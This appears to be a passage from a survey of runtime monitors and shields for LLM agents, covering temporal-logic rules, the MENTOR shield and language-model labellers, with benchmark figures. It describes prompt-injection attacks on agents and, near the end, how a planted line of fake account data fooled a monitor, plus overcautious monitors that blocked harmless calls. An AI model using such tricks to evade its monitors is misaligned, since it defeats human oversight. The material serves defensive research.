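For their main experiment, Kekatos and colleagues replayed published recordings through MonPoly rather than running agents. They checked the recordings against five general rules written in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to both data and elapsed time. Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

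| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The low figure for R-Judge is understandable, because many of its harmful cases involve bad advice or leaked information in free text. The false alarms on AgentDojo occur because its users send only one message, at the start, and have no opportunity to approve anything later. An automaton for "no payment without approval" would therefore never leave its first location and would flag every payment. On the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks, but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

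MonPoly itself was working correctly. Two independently built tools gave the same verdicts on all the STAC recordings, so a faster or formally verified monitor would have raised the same false alarms.

Some of the detections may also be accidental. The rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. An attacked agent usually works on the user's own task too, so an alarm about a legitimate email would count as an early detection.

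A rule that flags only payments to an account that has not appeared in earlier account data works better than one that flags every payment. The corresponding rule for email flags only recipients who have not appeared in a directory entry.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
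| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44% to 24% means six false alarms instead of eleven. In 700 harmless banking runs recorded from other models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. It still flags the first payment to any new supplier, and only an approval could show that such a payment is legitimate.

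Benchmarks could record these approvals. τ-bench's policy requires agents to ask before changing anything, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations the customer gives permission before the change. Those recordings have no attack labels, however, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to measure attack detection.

### Suggesting a permitted call

An agent that receives only a refusal may get stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a flight-booking run in which DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches. The monitor required user confirmation, which the manual called for only in certain tasks. In another task, the user wanted a business-class seat that the rules did not allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting economy class, and five runs ended with no flight.

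MENTOR is a shield that also tells the agent what to do next. Claude Opus 5 first translates a company's manual into linear temporal logic formulas and constraints on tool-call arguments. Another language-model agent writes example traces and labels them as allowed or forbidden, and the translation is revised until the formulas agree with the labels or a limit on rounds is reached. This process can reveal mistakes but does not prove that the formulas capture the manual.

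A program then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, as for the timed shields in the previous section. In each state, the program marks the calls that would break a rule or make a violation unavoidable, and the calls that would make progress on an unmet requirement. For example, if the manual requires a distance check before any booking and the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without one, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the exact distance check to run. It also prevents the agent from finishing while the booking is missing, up to a fixed number of calls.

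This version, the prompt shield, relies on the agent to follow the advice. A second version, the token shield, changes the model's token probabilities. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to forbidden tools. For a token that continues a useful call, it adds 0.5 · b to the probability, where b starts at 1 and grows by one for each step in which the agent does not make that call. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable but form a forbidden combination.

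The next table gives the share of tasks on which all five of an agent's runs succeeded. The bank tasks come from the AgentOrca benchmark and the others from MANTRA.

| Agent and domain | No shield | Prompt shield |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B, bank | 37% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, bank | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34% | 61% |
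| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 55% | 64% |

Part of the improvement is in consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of its individual airline runs both with and without the shield, but with the shield its successes were more often on the same tasks. Small differences deserve little weight, because the paper reports Qwen3's unshielded rate on one MANTRA domain as 45% in one table and 28% in another.

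Anand and colleagues call the added time negligible, which describes the prompt shield better than the token shield. On the retail tasks, the token shield raised Llama 3.1's time per call from 0.51 to 2.18 seconds and the number of calls per task from about 10 to 23. Multiplying these averages gives an increase from roughly five seconds per task to 50. But the small model succeeded far more consistently with the token shield.

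### How much of this fits a finite automaton

If a designer fixes all the names and values in advance, most of the rules in these four studies become finite automata. The table lists what requires more than a finite automaton.

| System | Data | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | arguments, earlier results, database contents | none |
| VIGIL | the same value in two events | none, as its bounded responses count events |
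| Offline replay | payees and recipients | three rules, on hand-written logs |
| MENTOR | separate duties for each route or order, limits on arguments | none |

None of the four rule languages can match the start of each nested task to its end, so a rule about delegated subtasks would still need a stack. The extra power these systems use is mostly the ability to remember and compare values, which neither a clock nor a stack with a finite alphabet provides.

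### Language models that turn text into events

Some events appear only as free text, such as a user approving a purchase with "fine, go ahead" or a tool reporting a distance in a full sentence. MENTOR therefore uses a second language model as a labeller. This model converts the task description into a structured request before the first call, then assigns each free-text result either one label, such as "at least 500 km", from a short list or no label.

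Structured fields can also omit information that a monitor needs. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical flights in a war zone. The cargo field on a flight's manifest contains only the word "cargo", but the accompanying text mentions ammunition. A monitor that ignores the text would let the aircraft cross the front line under a protective medical marking.

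A wrong label from the labeller gives the automaton a wrong trace, as with the missed pedestrian. Anand and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the labeller. These are the shares of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts in one MANTRA domain, whose tasks include treating patients.

| Labeller | Qwen3 as agent | Gemma 4 as agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% |
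| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 60% |
| Five open models without this training | 2% to 7% | 5% to 9% |

Without a shield, the two agents succeeded in all five attempts on 33% and 23% of the tasks, and five out of five is a harder test than three out of three. A shield with a poor labeller was therefore much worse than no shield. On the retail tasks, however, the choice of labeller made little difference. A good result in one domain does not carry over to another, so an engineer has to test the labeller on the actual rules and texts. Price is a smaller concern, as labelling with GPT-4.1 cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task.

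Simple keyword lists also misclassify tools. The list in the replay study classified 47 of 54 tool names correctly. In an early version, the fragment "ack", meant to recognise approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

Attackers can try to produce wrong events. Under the rule about unknown accounts, an account counts as known if it has appeared in earlier data, so an attacker can plant a line that looks like such data. One line made the attacker's account count as known in 94% of the flagged banking runs, and the same trick worked in 99% of the flagged email runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues then accepted a value only if it came from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. The trick no longer worked in any run, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the queried tool could still defeat this check. A language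 model that labels the planted text is also vulnerable, because the text may contain instructions addressed to it.

Approvals are safest when they do not pass through a language model, for example when the user presses a button that sends the approval directly to the monitor. Agent-C's experiments added a tool, *action_confirmed*, that records the customer's approval. But if the agent decides when to call it, the record is only as reliable as the agent's interpretation of the customer's reply.

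Where text is unavoidable, the labeller should be able to return "unsure". The study of medical flights uses four verdicts instead of two, so that a component's guess cannot force a definite refusal. The designer must then decide how to handle uncertain calls. Since a tool call can wait, the enforcer can hold it and ask the user, which takes some time but avoids both a wrong refusal and an irreversible mistake.
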